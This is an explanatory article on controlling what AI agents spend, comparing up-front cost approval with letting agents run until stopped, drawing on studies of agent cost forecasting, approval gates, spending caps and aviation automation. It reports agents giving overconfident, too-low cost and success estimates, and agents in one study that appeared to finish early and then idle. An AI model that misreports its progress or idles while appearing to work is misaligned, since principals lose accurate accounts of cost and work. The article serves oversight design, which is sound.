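# Approving an AI agent's budget in advance, or letting it run until stopped

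## What are the two designs, and what lies between them?

An AI agent pursues a task by repeatedly calling a language model and a set of tools, choosing its own next step each time. People use agents to repair software, search the web, analyse data and order goods. A job can take minutes or days, and it costs money throughout. The agent's principal, the person or organisation it works for, pays for the computation to run the model, for paid services and sometimes for purchases.

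A principal can control that bill in two basic ways. Under estimate-then-approve, the agent states a projected cost and waits for consent before it spends. Under run-until-interrupted, the agent keeps acting until it finishes or until a person or an automatic limit stops it. Many products mix the two, and some offer both as settings.

### Where the money goes

Both designs rest on the same loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes it for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The program sends the model a prompt containing the principal's request, standing instructions and a list of available tools. The model returns either a final message, which ends the loop, or a request to use a tool, for instance to run a command. If the model requests a tool, the program runs it, appends the output to the prompt and calls the model again.

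Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* gives a small example in which the principal asks the model to fix the failing tests in one file. On the first call, the model requests a test run, and three tests fail. On the second, it reads the source file and the test file. On the third, it edits the source and reruns the tests, which all pass, and on the fourth it writes a one-line report. Anthropic's sample output for a similar job shows a cost of about three cents.

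Each model call costs money because providers bill for the tokens the model reads and writes. A token is a unit of text, typically a few characters long. Some tool calls cost nothing extra, such as opening a local file, while others query a paid database, rent a server or place an order. The result of a tool call also adds to the cost of every later model call, because it joins the prompt and the model reads the whole prompt each time.

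To see the size of that last effect, suppose the first prompt has 10,000 tokens and each step adds 2,000. After n calls the model has processed 10,000n + 1,000n(n − 1) tokens, which is about 3 million for fifty calls and about 11 million, nearly four times as many, for a hundred. Agent builders have two remedies. With prompt caching, the provider reuses its earlier computation on the unchanged beginning of the prompt. Bolin explains that as long as caching works, the computation needed to run the model grows linearly with the conversation instead of quadratically. With compaction, the program replaces old history with a summary. But changing the available tools partway through can invalidate the cache, and an agent may make hundreds of tool calls before it answers. So the price of a job depends heavily on the number of steps, which nobody knows at the start.

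*BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates two kinds of spending. The internal budget is what the agent's own computation may consume, mostly tokens. The external budget is what its actions may commit in the world, such as money, time or stock. The paper's example of external spending is an agent that manages a warehouse over 24 weeks under limits on dollars, weeks and storage space. These limits interact, since extra stock can raise revenue but takes up storage space. The distinction matters for control because an agent can commit a large external budget while using very little of its internal one. It might need only a few hundred tokens to order $50,000 of stock, and a token limit would not prevent that.

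### One job under each design

Suppose a developer wants a coding agent to spend the night repairing a test suite with forty failing tests. The figures that follow are invented, but the sequence is typical.

Under estimate-then-approve, the agent first inspects the code. This already costs money because producing an estimate uses tokens, which is why Lin and colleagues kept estimation out of the agents' working runs in their experiments. After ten minutes the agent quotes $4 to $9. The developer, who has stayed up for the quote, approves spending up to $9 and goes to bed. At 2 a.m. the agent has almost used up the $9 and six tests still fail, so it sends a top-up request, which is a request during the work for more than the principal first approved. Nobody reads it until seven, so the developer loses five hours of work but no money. If the agent had continued past $9 without asking, the excess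 would have been an overrun, which is spending beyond the estimate or the approved amount.

Under run-until-interrupted, the developer types the request and goes to bed. If things go well, the agent finishes at three, having spent $12, and the test suite passes in the morning. If they go badly, the agent tries one change after another on a test that fails at random, and the bill reaches $70 by seven because the developer, who could have stopped it at any point, was asleep.

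Anthropic's agent-building kit uses this second arrangement by default, at least for spending. It sets no limit on steps or dollars until the programmer adds one. Anthropic considers that fine for well-scoped tasks, notes that an open-ended request such as "improve this codebase" can run long, and recommends a budget for agents in production.

Anthropic's *Find bugs with ultrareview* describes a paid service that is close to the first arrangement. A group of agents searches a code change for bugs. Before the review starts, a dialog shows how much code it will cover and its likely cost, typically $5 to $25 depending on the size of the change. The user confirms, and the review runs in the background for five to ten minutes. A review is probably easier to price than an overnight repair, because the service can measure the change in advance and refuses very large ones. A user who stops a paid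 review early pays for the part that ran and gets no partial findings.

When a script launches the review, no dialog appears, because Anthropic treats running the command as consent to the billing. That is reasonable when a person types the command, but for a script that runs every night, it amounts to standing permission that someone gave once, perhaps months ago, without seeing the current price.

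### The mixtures

The designs in between differ most in what happens at 2 a.m., when the developer's bill reaches $9 and six tests still fail.

| Design | Before the agent starts | When the bill reaches $9 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Estimate-then-approve | The developer approves a quote of $4 to $9 | The agent asks for more and waits |
| Approval of a plan | The developer approves a list of changes | Work goes on if it keeps to the list |
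| Approval above a price threshold | The developer sets a price per step, say $2 | Work goes on unless the next step alone costs over $2 |
| Hard cap without approval | The developer sets a limit of $9 | The run ends, finished or not |
| Alert | The developer asks for a notice at $9 | A message goes out and work goes on |
| Delegated checker | The developer chooses a checker and its rules | The checker grants or refuses more money |
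| Run-until-interrupted | The developer sets nothing | Work goes on |

Plan approval controls cost only indirectly. Replit's *Managing spend* recommends plan approval to customers of its app-building agent who want more control over their bills. The agent shows what it intends to do, and the customer approves some changes and skips others. This limits the scope of the work, but a short plan can still be expensive. Replit's *AI billing* describes a separate check on spending, which is a confirmation before any paid action starts.

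A price threshold needs an approval gate, a point at which execution pauses until a person or a delegated checker says yes. The gate itself takes very little code:

```
cost = estimate_cost(action)
if cost > threshold:
    answer = ask_principal(action, cost)   # the run pauses here
    if answer is "no":
        tell_model("refused", reason)      # the action never runs
        return
run(action)
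```

*Guard the Spend*, a tutorial on building a data-analysis agent, uses a gate of this kind for database queries, which can scan terabytes and cost accordingly. The agent runs a query at once unless the estimated scan exceeds 50 gigabytes, in which case it pauses for approval and then resumes from the same step. The tutorial's estimator is deliberately crude. It assumes 1 gigabyte for any query containing the word "where", which normally introduces a filter, and 200 gigabytes for any other. A query with "where 1=1", which filters out nothing, would therefore run without approval. The tutorial recommends replacing this estimator with a real database's dry run, which reports how much data a query would scan without running it.

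Even with a perfect estimator, this gate checks each action separately and keeps no running total. A hundred queries of 40 gigabytes each would all go through. The overnight repair has the same problem, because its bill comes from many model calls that each cost a few cents.

The developer wants a price for the whole operation before it runs. A user of Cursor, an AI code editor, asked for this in *Pre-execution cost estimate / confirmation for expensive operations*, suggesting a warning whenever the estimate passed an amount such as $1. Cursor replied that an exact figure is technically hard to produce beforehand, because usage depends on the model's output, its tool calls and any extra material the agent pulls in. It said a rough estimate was possible in principle, and for the time being pointed to its existing spending limits and alerts.

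Alerts and hard caps are easy to confuse on a settings page. An alert gives notice that spending has reached a threshold but doesn't stop it by itself, while a hard cap is a limit meant to halt further spending. When a run reaches the dollar cap in Anthropic's kit, the program gets an error status instead of a final answer, along with an identifier for resuming the session later. Spending can still exceed a cap, because a call already under way may finish after the limit is reached. The amount spent beyond the cap before spending stops is called the overshoot. One way to guard against it is reservation, in which the system sets aside the largest possible cost of a call before making it and refunds what the call doesn't use.

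AWS's *Agent cost governance and continuous optimization* recommends capping each reasoning cycle, each task and each day, and slowing an agent down or sending it to an approval step before shutting it off. The guidance is meant to keep teams from either giving agents unlimited spending authority or restricting them so heavily that they fail to complete their tasks. *Concordat* (2026), a framework for building agents, combines approvals and budgets in one program. Only an approver can decide certain steps, and each run has a separate budget of tokens, tool calls and dollars. The run ends when any one of these runs out. If one agent hands work to another, the second agent's budget comes out of the first's, so the two cannot spend the same dollar twice.

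The remaining mixture still requires approval for some actions, but an automated reviewer gives it instead of a person. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes such a setting for Codex, which normally works inside a sandbox that restricts the files and network connections it can reach. When Codex needs to act outside the sandbox, a separate reviewer agent decides whether the action should run and gives its reasons. According to *Running Codex safely*, OpenAI uses this setting itself so that routine work proceeds while riskier actions still stop. Anthropic has a comparable mode in which a classifier, a model that sorts requests into allowed and forbidden, answers the permission prompts.

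These checkers, like most of the approval settings that agents ship with, assess what an action might do but not whether it is worth the price. Microsoft's *Run modes*, for example, offers a choice between Review, in which the agent proposes an action and a person approves or denies it, and Autonomous, in which the agent acts immediately and reports afterwards. Neither mode specifies an amount to spend. Programmers often let an agent read files without asking because reading changes nothing, but a single large file can add thousands of tokens to every later call. A principal can therefore approve every risky action by hand and still get an unexpectedly large bill.

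### Consent and exception

Aviation had terms for this choice decades earlier. Under management by consent, the machine proposes an action and waits for a person to approve it. Under management by exception, it acts unless the person vetoes the action. The Airbus A320 uses management by consent when leaving cruising altitude, since it will not begin a programmed descent until the pilot takes an enabling action. Researchers who study remotely operated vehicles adopted the same terms, and some have compared the two modes in experiments.

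*Automation management strategies*, a survey of 206 airline pilots, found that they strongly preferred consent, most often for reasons of control. Their preference moved towards exception when time was short, workload was high or the task was not critical. They might well have let an overnight code repair go ahead without approving it first.

The survey also covered a third strategy, full automation, which fits the sleeping developer better than management by exception does, because somebody has to be awake to use a veto. Run-until-interrupted is management by exception only while the principal is watching, and becomes full automation, limited by any caps the principal has set, once the principal leaves.

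Early language-model agents offered this choice. AutoGPT, an open-source agent released in 2023, asked its user to authorise each step unless the user switched on continuous mode, which Packt's *What is continuous mode?* presents as a way to automate work without constant oversight. AutoGPT's developers advised against the mode in their user guide, warning that it is "potentially dangerous" and may cause the agent to "run forever". The guide lists two ways to stop the agent: limiting the number of steps and pressing Ctrl+C.

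### Four measures for comparing them

Accuracy of estimates comes first, because a principal's approval means little if the quote is bad. Accuracy depends on whether the final cost falls within the quoted range and on how narrow that range is. A quote of $1 to $1,000 would nearly always be right but would be too wide to be useful.

The burden on the principal includes the number of requests and the time it takes to judge each one properly. It also includes delay, like the five hours the agent spent waiting for the developer to wake up. Run-until-interrupted keeps this burden low only if the principal leaves the agent alone instead of staying up to watch the bill.

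The size of overruns is the easiest of the four to read off an invoice, but a run with no estimate and no approved amount cannot strictly have an overrun, however large the bill. For those runs, the useful figures are total spending compared with the value of the finished work and, if there was a cap, the amount spent beyond it.

Harm prevented is the hardest to measure, since it depends on what an agent would have done without the control. It is also only loosely related to the bill, because an agent can delete a production database with one short command that costs less than a cent.

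## Can an agent say in advance what a job will cost?

An agent can say only roughly what a job will cost, and its forecast in tokens is usually too low. The most detailed evidence is about coding agents. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asked such agents to forecast their own token use and compared the forecasts with their actual use.

Eight models each attempted all 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified four times, for a total of 16,000 runs. SWE-bench Verified is a standard test set of real issues from open-source software projects, with tests that check each fix. The models were Claude Sonnet 3.7, 4 and 4.5, GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Kimi K2 and Qwen3-Coder, and all of them ran inside OpenHands, an open-source agent program. In separate sessions, each model also made three forecasts for every problem.

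### Why the bill is hard to foresee

The coding jobs used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a multi-turn chat about code, mainly because the conversation was read repeatedly. This rereading can make a cost estimate badly wrong. The agent in the earlier example starts with a prompt of 10,000 tokens, which grows by 2,000 a step. Bai and colleagues list GPT-5's prices at the time as $1.25 per million tokens of new input, $0.125 for cached input and $10 for output. If the model writes 300 of the 2,000 tokens added at each step, fifty steps cost about $0.64 and a hundred cost about $1.90. So even with caching, an estimator that expects fifty steps when the job takes a hundred will underestimate the cost by a factor of about three.

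The cost also depends on when the agent reads something. *TokenCast* (Ouyang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple rule: if a stretch of work adds g tokens to the conversation and n calls follow it, those tokens add n × g to the later total. A 15,000-token log opened at step 5 of a fifty-step job adds 675,000 tokens to the calls that follow, while the same log opened at step 45 adds only 75,000. The agent can't forecast the bill exactly without knowing which files it will open and in what order, and that depends on test results it hasn't seen yet.

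Input makes up nearly all the tokens in these jobs, but its share of the cost depends on token prices and on how well caching works. In the real coding sessions that *TraceLab* (2026) analyses, re-reading old context made up 59.5% of the cost and output 11.2%. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (Smékal, 2026) reports on 2,700 runs of a newer model, Kimi K3, on five SWE-bench problems. In those runs, output was 2.7% of the tokens but 51.1% of the cost, partly because 96.3% of the input came from the cache. An estimate in dollars therefore needs a separate forecast for each kind of token.

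### How much the same job varies

Bai and colleagues found that the cost of running the same agent on the same problem varies by about 2 times on average, and by 30 times in the most extreme case. To get the average, they divided the cost of the most expensive of the four runs on each problem by the cost of the cheapest, then averaged that ratio over the 500 problems.

The figure of 2 also depends on there being only four runs, because more repeats make an unusually cheap or expensive run more likely. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026) reports ten repeats of each task, with the most expensive run typically using about 2.5 times as much input as the cheapest. Smékal repeated each setting fifteen times and found a typical spread of 1.34, so about two-thirds of runs cost between 1/1.34 and 1.34 times the usual amount.

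These results are more consistent than they seem. If costs follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale with a spread of 1.34, the most expensive of four runs should cost about 1.8 times as much as the cheapest, and the most expensive of ten about 2.5 times as much. A 30-fold gap would almost never happen under that curve. The extreme cases probably come from something other than ordinary variation, such as an agent that repeats the same steps without making progress or one that gives up early.

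Bai and colleagues found some evidence that agents go in circles. In the more expensive runs of a problem, the agents repeatedly viewed and edited the same files. When the researchers ranked the four runs of each problem by cost, success rose modestly from the cheapest run to the next and then levelled off. When they ranked the runs by output tokens instead, success peaked at intermediate cost and fell in the most expensive runs.

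Every model also tended to use more tokens on the 100 problems that no model solved than on the 230 that all of them solved. The difference was under half a million tokens for GPT-5 and about 2 million for Kimi K2. So to forecast the cost of a job well, an agent would need some idea of whether it will fail.

A human estimate of how long a job would take doesn't help much in predicting how many tokens an agent will use. SWE-bench Verified includes experts' ratings of how long each problem would take a professional developer. Bai and colleagues compared these ratings with token use and got a Kendall coefficient of 0.32, where 1 means that two rankings agree completely and 0 that they are unrelated. Of the problems rated at under 15 minutes, 6.7% used more tokens than the average problem rated at over an hour. Of those rated at over an hour, 11.1% used fewer tokens than the average problem rated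 at under 15 minutes.

### Asking the agent for a figure

For the forecasts, Bai and colleagues let the agent use its usual tools to read the code and run existing tests, but required it to return an estimate instead of a fix. The agent had to estimate input and output tokens separately, break the estimate down by stage of work, and give a confidence between 0 and 1. They also told it not to round to hundreds or thousands, so the figures looked far more precise than they were.

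The best correlation between forecast and actual token use was 0.39, for output tokens with Claude Sonnet 4.5. For input tokens, the best was 0.38, with Kimi K2. Most of the other models did worse, and Gemini 3 Pro did much worse. All eight models' forecasts were mostly too low, especially for input tokens, where they stayed in a narrow range even when actual use ran into the millions.

The worked example in the prompt helped the agents estimate. It gave a total of about 1.27 million tokens, and Bai and colleagues removed it to check whether the agents were staying close to that number. Without it, most models failed to stick to estimating at all, and the two that managed it, Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, underestimated even more. Their correlations fell to between 0.12 and 0.21.

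The cost of estimating varied widely between models. A forecast cost less than 6% as much as the job with GPT-5.2, 32% as much with Sonnet 4.5, and more than twice as much with Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4. For a $5 repair, that is under 30 cents with GPT-5.2, $1.60 with Sonnet 4.5, and over $10 with either of the other two. The expensive forecasts weren't the most accurate. In a real product, some of this money might not be wasted, because an agent that goes straight on to the repair can use what it read while estimating. But a principal who rejects the estimate pays for it without getting the repair.

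### What an approver can do with a correlation of 0.39

Squaring the correlation gives 0.15, so a straight-line rule based on the best forecasts would account for about 15% of the variation in use between problems. If an approver already had a range of likely costs for coding jobs in general, seeing the agent's forecast for a particular job would let them narrow that range by only about 8%.

The forecasts are more useful for sorting jobs. If we assume for simplicity that forecasts and costs both follow bell curves, a correlation of 0.39 means the agent would pick the more expensive of two jobs about 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. If a manager held back the tenth of jobs with the highest forecasts for review, about a quarter of them would be among the most expensive tenth, compared with one in ten under random selection. This helps very little when a developer has one job to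 approve. It might be useful to a company that runs thousands of jobs, though about three-quarters of the most expensive tenth would still go through without review.

Bai and colleagues similarly think that forecasts of this quality could support early warnings or a request for explicit approval before an expensive run, but not exact prices.

Even a high correlation wouldn't show that the forecasts were accurate, because correlation doesn't measure whether they are too high or too low overall. If an agent always forecast a third of the true bill, the correlation would be perfect, but its principal would pay three times the quote. Tripling the forecasts would fix that error. The errors agents actually make are harder to fix because their forecasts stay in a narrow band, so expensive jobs need a larger correction than cheap ones, and nobody knows beforehand which kind a job is.

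The agents seem to be bad at predicting even how many tokens a problem typically takes. Random variation between runs probably isn't the main reason for the weak correlations, because Bai and colleagues report token use as an average over each problem's four runs, which smooths out much of that variation.

### Newer models

The developers of these models have since released newer ones, and no published study appears to have tested whether the strongest models of late 2026 can forecast their token use or dollar cost. The closest is a September 2026 paper in which Ouyang and colleagues repeated the self-forecasting test with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and three open-weight models, on 144 of the SWE-bench problems and three other sets of tasks. They ran the three commercial models at their lowest reasoning settings.

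They measured average error instead of correlation, so their results can't be compared directly with the 0.39. On the SWE-bench problems, GPT-5.4 missed by 152,000 tokens on average, which is 32% of the average job's 476,000. Someone who ignored the job and always quoted the median of past SWE-bench jobs would have missed by 179,000. Inspecting the code and thinking about the problem reduced that error by only about 15%. Across the six models, the improvement over the median was between 12% and 22%.

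The agents did worse when they had to give a range. Ouyang and colleagues asked for a 5th and a 95th percentile, and the real figure should fall between the two 90% of the time. On tasks run repeatedly, it did so 52.7% of the time. An approver who relied on such ranges would find the real figure outside them on nearly half the jobs.

Other work from 2026 also suggests that models underestimate how many tokens they will use. In a pilot on a puzzle game and a search task, Lin and colleagues asked five models for a single estimate at the start, and each guessed too low more often than too high. Weaker models were more optimistic, which is some reason to expect stronger ones to do better.

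In the newest results on time, from *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) asked Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra to forecast how long they would take on tasks from 18 benchmarks. The forecasts were mostly too high, whereas those in Bai and colleagues' token data tended to be too low. Both findings can be true, because an agent can wait an hour for a test suite while using no tokens. But the tendency to guess too low may not carry over to current models or to other units. Earlier in the year, *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (2026) reported that models could not tell which of two tasks would take them longer. They scored at or below chance, though the study had chosen pairs in which the harder-looking task was not reliably the slower one.

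AgentTime also suggests getting round the problem by telling the agent how long to work. GPT-6 Astra finished 63% of its runs within 5% of the requested time and typically missed by a factor of 1.2. Fable 5.1 typically missed by a factor of 2.9 because, except on open-ended work, it took about as long as the task needed, regardless of the requested time. A fixed working time makes the length of a job predictable, but it doesn't guarantee a finished result or even useful work. In 14 of 158 Astra runs that Ofengenden and Andriushchenko reviewed, the agent appeared to finish early and then slept.

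### Quoting from the record of past jobs

The principal or the provider could estimate a job's cost from similar finished jobs instead of asking the agent. They would sort those jobs by cost and read off the percentiles. A quote might then be "half of these jobs cost under $6, and nine in ten cost under $14".

The percentiles matter because the average is misleading. The coding sessions in *TraceLab* cost $9.70 on average, but the median was $0.61 and one session in a hundred cost $178 or more. A principal told to expect about $10 will overestimate most sessions and be unprepared for the most expensive ones.

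Even with a perfect record, the range of likely costs is fairly wide. With the run-to-run spread of 1.34 that Smékal measured, a job that typically costs $6 will cost between about $3.70 and $9.70 nine times out of ten. The agent in the overnight example quoted $4 to $9, which would have been wrong about one time in six even if the agent had known the typical cost of that repair exactly.

No one has a perfect record, and it is easy to compare jobs that aren't alike. Smékal found that moving Kimi K3 from its lowest to its highest thinking effort raised the average cost of a run from about $0.12 to $0.56. Cutting a full task description down to a short user story raised the cost by about 30%, ranging from 13% on one problem to 115% on another. The program that runs the agent also makes a difference. In Ouyang and colleagues' data, the median SWE-bench run with Claude Opus 4.6 took 258,000 tokens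 in one program and 471,000 in another, but with Qwen3.8-27B the first program used more tokens. A record is therefore only good for the same model, program and settings.

When Smékal predicted the cost of a new problem from only four others, the typical error was 161%. The correlation with the costs of individual runs was 0.08, lower than for most of the agents' own guesses in Bai and colleagues' study. One low-effort trial run of the new problem, which cost 11 cents, cut the error to 36% and raised the correlation to 0.72. Even then, a budget had to be 1.9 times the prediction to cover the true cost in 90% of settings. Ten trial runs reduced the error only to 25%.

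But the trial run is a complete attempt at the job. The solve rate was 98% or higher on four of the five problems, so the trial will often fix the bug, leaving no further work to price. The method makes more sense for a job that runs every night, or for someone who wants to know what a higher effort setting would cost.

With a larger record, a statistical model can use features of the job instead of one median for every job. Ouyang and colleagues trained such a predictor on past runs. For SWE-bench jobs with GPT-5.4, its forecasts before the start were off by 144,000 tokens on average, slightly better than the agent's own 152,000. With Claude Opus 4.6, the agent's own forecasts were better, off by 139,000 tokens against the predictor's 151,000. Across all tasks and models, the predictor was less accurate than the best of four other methods in 15 of 24 comparisons made before the start. The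 predictor had a clear advantage only when it could revise its forecast while the agent worked.

The predictor was much better at ranges, though. Its 90% ranges contained the real figure 82.0% of the time, compared with 52.7% for the agents' own ranges, because they were about twice as wide. The wider ranges are more useful to an approver, since the agents' narrow ones implied too much certainty. The predictor also takes only about 2 milliseconds to make a forecast at the start of a job and makes no model calls, so the developer could have had an estimate immediately instead of waiting ten minutes.

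Software teams already have another kind of record: the sizes they assign to planned work, in units such as story points. *ACEM* (El-Ramly, 2026) proposes a formula that converts these sizes into expected tokens and adds the cost of human review and infrastructure. El-Ramly has not yet set the formula's constants or tested it on real projects. The conversion may be imprecise, because story points are a team's judgment of how hard a task is, and the experts' difficulty ratings in SWE-bench predicted cost only weakly.

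Spending limits can bias a record of what jobs cost. If a run stops at a $9 limit, the principal learns only that the job would have cost more than $9. These runs are the expensive ones, so leaving them out makes jobs look cheaper than they are. *How Efficient Is Your Agent?* (Maor Lotan, Feldman and Romano, 2026) addresses this with a method that sets an upper bound for each job before it starts, using a setting that it adjusts after each result. With a target of 90%, a job that exceeds its bound moves the setting nine units towards higher bounds, and a job that stays within its bound moves it one unit back. The setting therefore holds steady only when about nine jobs in ten stay within their bounds. When runs are stopped early, the method continues a random selection of them in a sandbox and gives extra weight to any that exceed their bounds, to account for the stopped runs it did not continue.

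In their experiments on software engineering, document retrieval and instruction following, this method came closer to the 90% target than a simpler calibrated method did, and its bounds were tighter. However, the bounds are in steps, and a job that takes twice the expected steps can cost three times as much as expected. The 90% is also an average over a series of jobs, not a guarantee for any single job. If costs are as uneven as those in *TraceLab*, the 10% of jobs that exceed their bounds could account for most of the total cost.

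## Can an agent tell during the work that it will overrun or fail?

An agent can partly tell, but usually too late to save most of the money. Halfway through a job, it has read the code and seen some test results, and a program can supply its spending so far. Lin and colleagues built BAGEN to measure how well agents use that information. On runs that were going to fail, the agents mostly kept predicting success until the budget was nearly gone.

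### Asking at every turn

The agent first works through a task with no budget limit while a program logs each step and its cost. The researchers then replay the log to the same model, one turn at a time. At each turn, the model receives the history, the amount spent so far and a budget. It must give a range for the remaining cost or answer "impossible", meaning it can no longer finish within the budget. The log contains the rest of the run, so the researchers can check every answer.

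On runs that succeed, each range gets a score:

score = coverage × tightness, where tightness = 1 − (high − low) / true remaining cost

Coverage is 1 if the range contains the number of tokens the agent goes on to use and 0 if it doesn't, and tightness cannot go below 0. Suppose the agent uses 10,000 more tokens. A range of 8,000 to 12,000 contains that number and is 4,000 wide, so it scores 1 × (1 − 4,000/10,000) = 0.6. A range of 11,000 to 12,000 scores 0 because it misses. A range of 5,000 to 15,000 also scores 0 because its width equals the true number, although an approver might find it useful. The rule is strict, and the share of ranges that contain the true number is easier to interpret.

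The four kinds of task included Sokoban, a puzzle in which the agent pushes boxes onto targets, with a budget of 2,500 tokens. In Search-R1, the agent answers questions that take several searches, with a budget of 3,500 tokens. The coding tasks came from SWE-bench, with up to 160 turns each.

The fourth was the warehouse task, in which the agent orders electronics from factories and supplies five retailers, using sales data from a real US distributor. It starts with $500,000 and no stock, and sea freight takes about a month. It has to reach a target amount of cash while keeping to its limits on money, time and space. The researchers set these targets and limits so that half the runs could meet them and half could not.

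The models were GPT-5.2 Instant, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3-235B, all with reasoning switched off or set low. More reasoning or the newer models of late 2026 might improve the estimates.

### Optimism until late in the run

In all twenty combinations of model and task, when the predicted range missed the true remaining cost, it was more often too low than too high. On the coding tasks, the best model's ranges contained the true cost 44% of the time and the worst model's 6.5%.

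On failing runs, the models still rated the task feasible more than 70% of the time after 60% of the budget was spent. That rate fell sharply only in the last fifth of the budget. A warning at that point would reach the developer with a $9 limit after the agent had spent at least $7.20.

Skill at a task correlated only weakly with skill at estimating its cost, at about 0.35, though Lin and colleagues report this figure for slightly different pairs of measures in different places. On Search-R1, for example, Opus answered the most questions correctly, but Sonnet's estimated ranges contained the true cost more often. A principal therefore can't assume that a more capable agent will give better warnings.

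Seeing more of the run changed the models' answers but didn't reliably improve them. Gemini judged feasibility on Sokoban much better over the whole run than at the first turn, while Qwen got worse on the coding tasks. In the warehouse, the agents usually predicted storage space better than a simple rule that multiplies the average amount used per turn so far by the number of turns left. For money, the rule was often about as good as the agents.

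Agents are also poor at telling whether their work will be correct. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, took 100 difficult coding tasks and asked a second copy of the model to estimate each run's chance of success when it was 25%, 50% and 75% complete. Claude Opus 4.5's average estimate fell from 58% to 37% to 17%, while 27% of its runs succeeded. Its estimates fell about as much on the runs that succeeded as on those that failed, so a falling estimate was little evidence that a run would fail. Given one successful run and one failed run at the 75% mark, Opus would have rated the successful one higher about 52% of the time, GPT-5.2-Codex 53% and Gemini 3 Pro 64%.

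*EmbodiedMonitor* (2026) found that eight models also made overly optimistic forecasts on embodied tasks, the kind of physical job a robot would do. The forecasts became lower and more accurate as work went on, but even after finishing, the models generally overestimated how much they had completed.

### Stopping when the agent answers "impossible"

Acting on the warnings saves money even though they come late. Lin and colleagues calculated that having a program end each run at the first "impossible" would have saved 28% to 64% of the tokens spent on failed runs, depending on the model, and lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. The savings are probably this large, even though most answers on failing runs are still "feasible", because one "impossible" is enough to end a run.

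The savings differ a lot between tasks. The ranges below run across the five models.

| Task | Tokens saved on failed runs | Answers that were false alarms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Search-R1 | 0–19% | 0–1.2% |
| Sokoban | 11–48% | 0–1.5% |
| SWE-bench | 7–51% | 0% |
| Warehouse | 42–91% | 3.9–14.8% |

The warehouse results raise the overall figure considerably, and they come from a setting where the researchers deliberately put half the targets out of reach. The SWE-bench row is a better guide for a coding agent. It shows no false alarms in the sampled turns, but the rule stopped only 44 of the 125 failed runs.

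This seems to conflict with the results of Kaddour and colleagues, whose models could barely tell good coding runs from bad ones. The results may differ because the models had to answer different questions. Lin and colleagues gave the model a budget and a tally, so it could sometimes see from the numbers that it would run out. It is harder to tell from the log whether a fix is correct.

Suppose a company runs 100 jobs at $10 each and 30 fail. If an early-stopping rule saves half the money spent on failures, that is $150. If it also stops three jobs that would have succeeded, replacing them costs about $43, because at a 70% success rate each success costs about $14. The net saving is about $107, or 11% of the bill.

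Lin and colleagues did not subtract the cost of asking from their savings, so the company still has to. Asking after every turn roughly doubles the number of model calls, and each call processes the conversation again, so the cost could easily cancel the 11% saving. Asking every tenth turn would cost much less and catch most failures only slightly later.

### What training improved

Lin and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to make these estimates on a simpler version of Sokoban. Before training, its judgments of whether the task was still feasible were correct 25.5% of the time, worse than a coin toss. Training on examples with the correct answers raised this to about 90%. The researchers think the model already had most of the ability and needed to learn the form of the answer.

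The ranges improved much less. At first, 10.5% of them contained the true remaining cost. This rose to 47% after the same kind of training, followed by reinforcement learning that rewarded narrow, correct ranges, and the midpoint was typically off by 28%. Training the model to give very wide ranges raised the share above 90%, but their midpoints were typically off by about 170%.

The method reached 47% on Sokoban, 57% on Search-R1 and 78.5% in the warehouse. But a model trained on one task kept only 17% to 36% of its score when tested on another, so a company would probably have to train an estimator on its own kind of work. The predictor that Ouyang and colleagues trained on past runs is an alternative, since it worked best when it could revise its forecast during the job.

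### What this means for top-up requests

An agent that recognises trouble late will also ask for more money late. It will probably ask for too little, because agents underestimate the remaining cost at every stage.

A principal should approve a top-up if the chance of success times the value of the finished job exceeds the further cost. Say the developer would pay $6 to have the last six tests fixed. The agent asks for $2 and estimates an 80% chance of success, so the expected value is $4.80 and the request looks worth approving. If the work will actually cost $4 and the chance is 40%, the expected value is only $2.40 and the developer should refuse. The agent usually underestimates the cost and overestimates its chance of success, and both errors make the request look better than it is.

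A series of small requests can go wrong even when the agent's figures are right. If each $2 top-up has a 40% chance of finishing the job, it is worth $2.40 and the developer should approve it. But about one time in five, three top-ups in a row will fail, leaving the developer with $6 spent on top of the original $9 and the tests still broken. The money already spent should affect the next decision only as evidence of how hard the job is. A job that has used up a quote and two top-ups is probably harder than it looked, so the estimated chance of success should fall below 40%.

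### Notice before the money runs out

The US government has a similar problem with contractors whose costs it reimburses. A standard clause in its purchasing rules, the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *52.232-20 Limitation of Cost* (1984), requires a contractor to give written notice when it has reason to believe that its costs so far, plus those it expects in the next 60 days, will exceed 75% of the estimated cost. The contractor must also give notice if it expects the total to be higher, or substantially lower, than the estimate. Either notice must include a revised estimate of the total.

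Because of the 60-day forecast, notice is normally due before the contractor has spent 75% of the estimate, although the clause is sometimes summarised as notice at 75%. Contracts can set the percentage anywhere from 75 to 85 and the period from 30 to 90 days. The government doesn't have to pay for costs above the estimate, and the contractor doesn't have to keep working beyond it, until the contracting officer raises the estimate in writing. An order for extra work raises the estimate only if the order states an increase. FAR still contained the clause in March 2026, though the wording may change because the FAR Council is rewriting the regulation.

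In the overnight repair, 75% of $9 is $6.75. Suppose the agent starts at 11 p.m. and spends $3 an hour. If the developer normally answers within an hour, the notice is due an hour before spending reaches $6.75, which is at 12:15 a.m., when the agent has spent $3.75. But the developer is asleep and won't answer until seven, so the forecast has to cover the whole night and the notice is due before the work starts. The developer should therefore decide before going to bed whether the agent may go past $9, and how far.

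The 75% test also suits agents because it doesn't depend on their judgment. A program can project the next hour's spending from the last hour's, much like the simple rule that did about as well as the agents on warehouse costs. The duty to report a change in the expected total is harder to apply to agents, because they get that forecast wrong.

Anthropic offers something close to the second half of this arrangement. *Budgets* (Avilla, 2026) describes a spending cap for a session of Anthropic's hosted agents. The session pauses when spending reaches the cap, and the developer can then raise or remove the cap. The service also reports spending as it accumulates, so a developer could add an earlier notice.

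### Good money after bad

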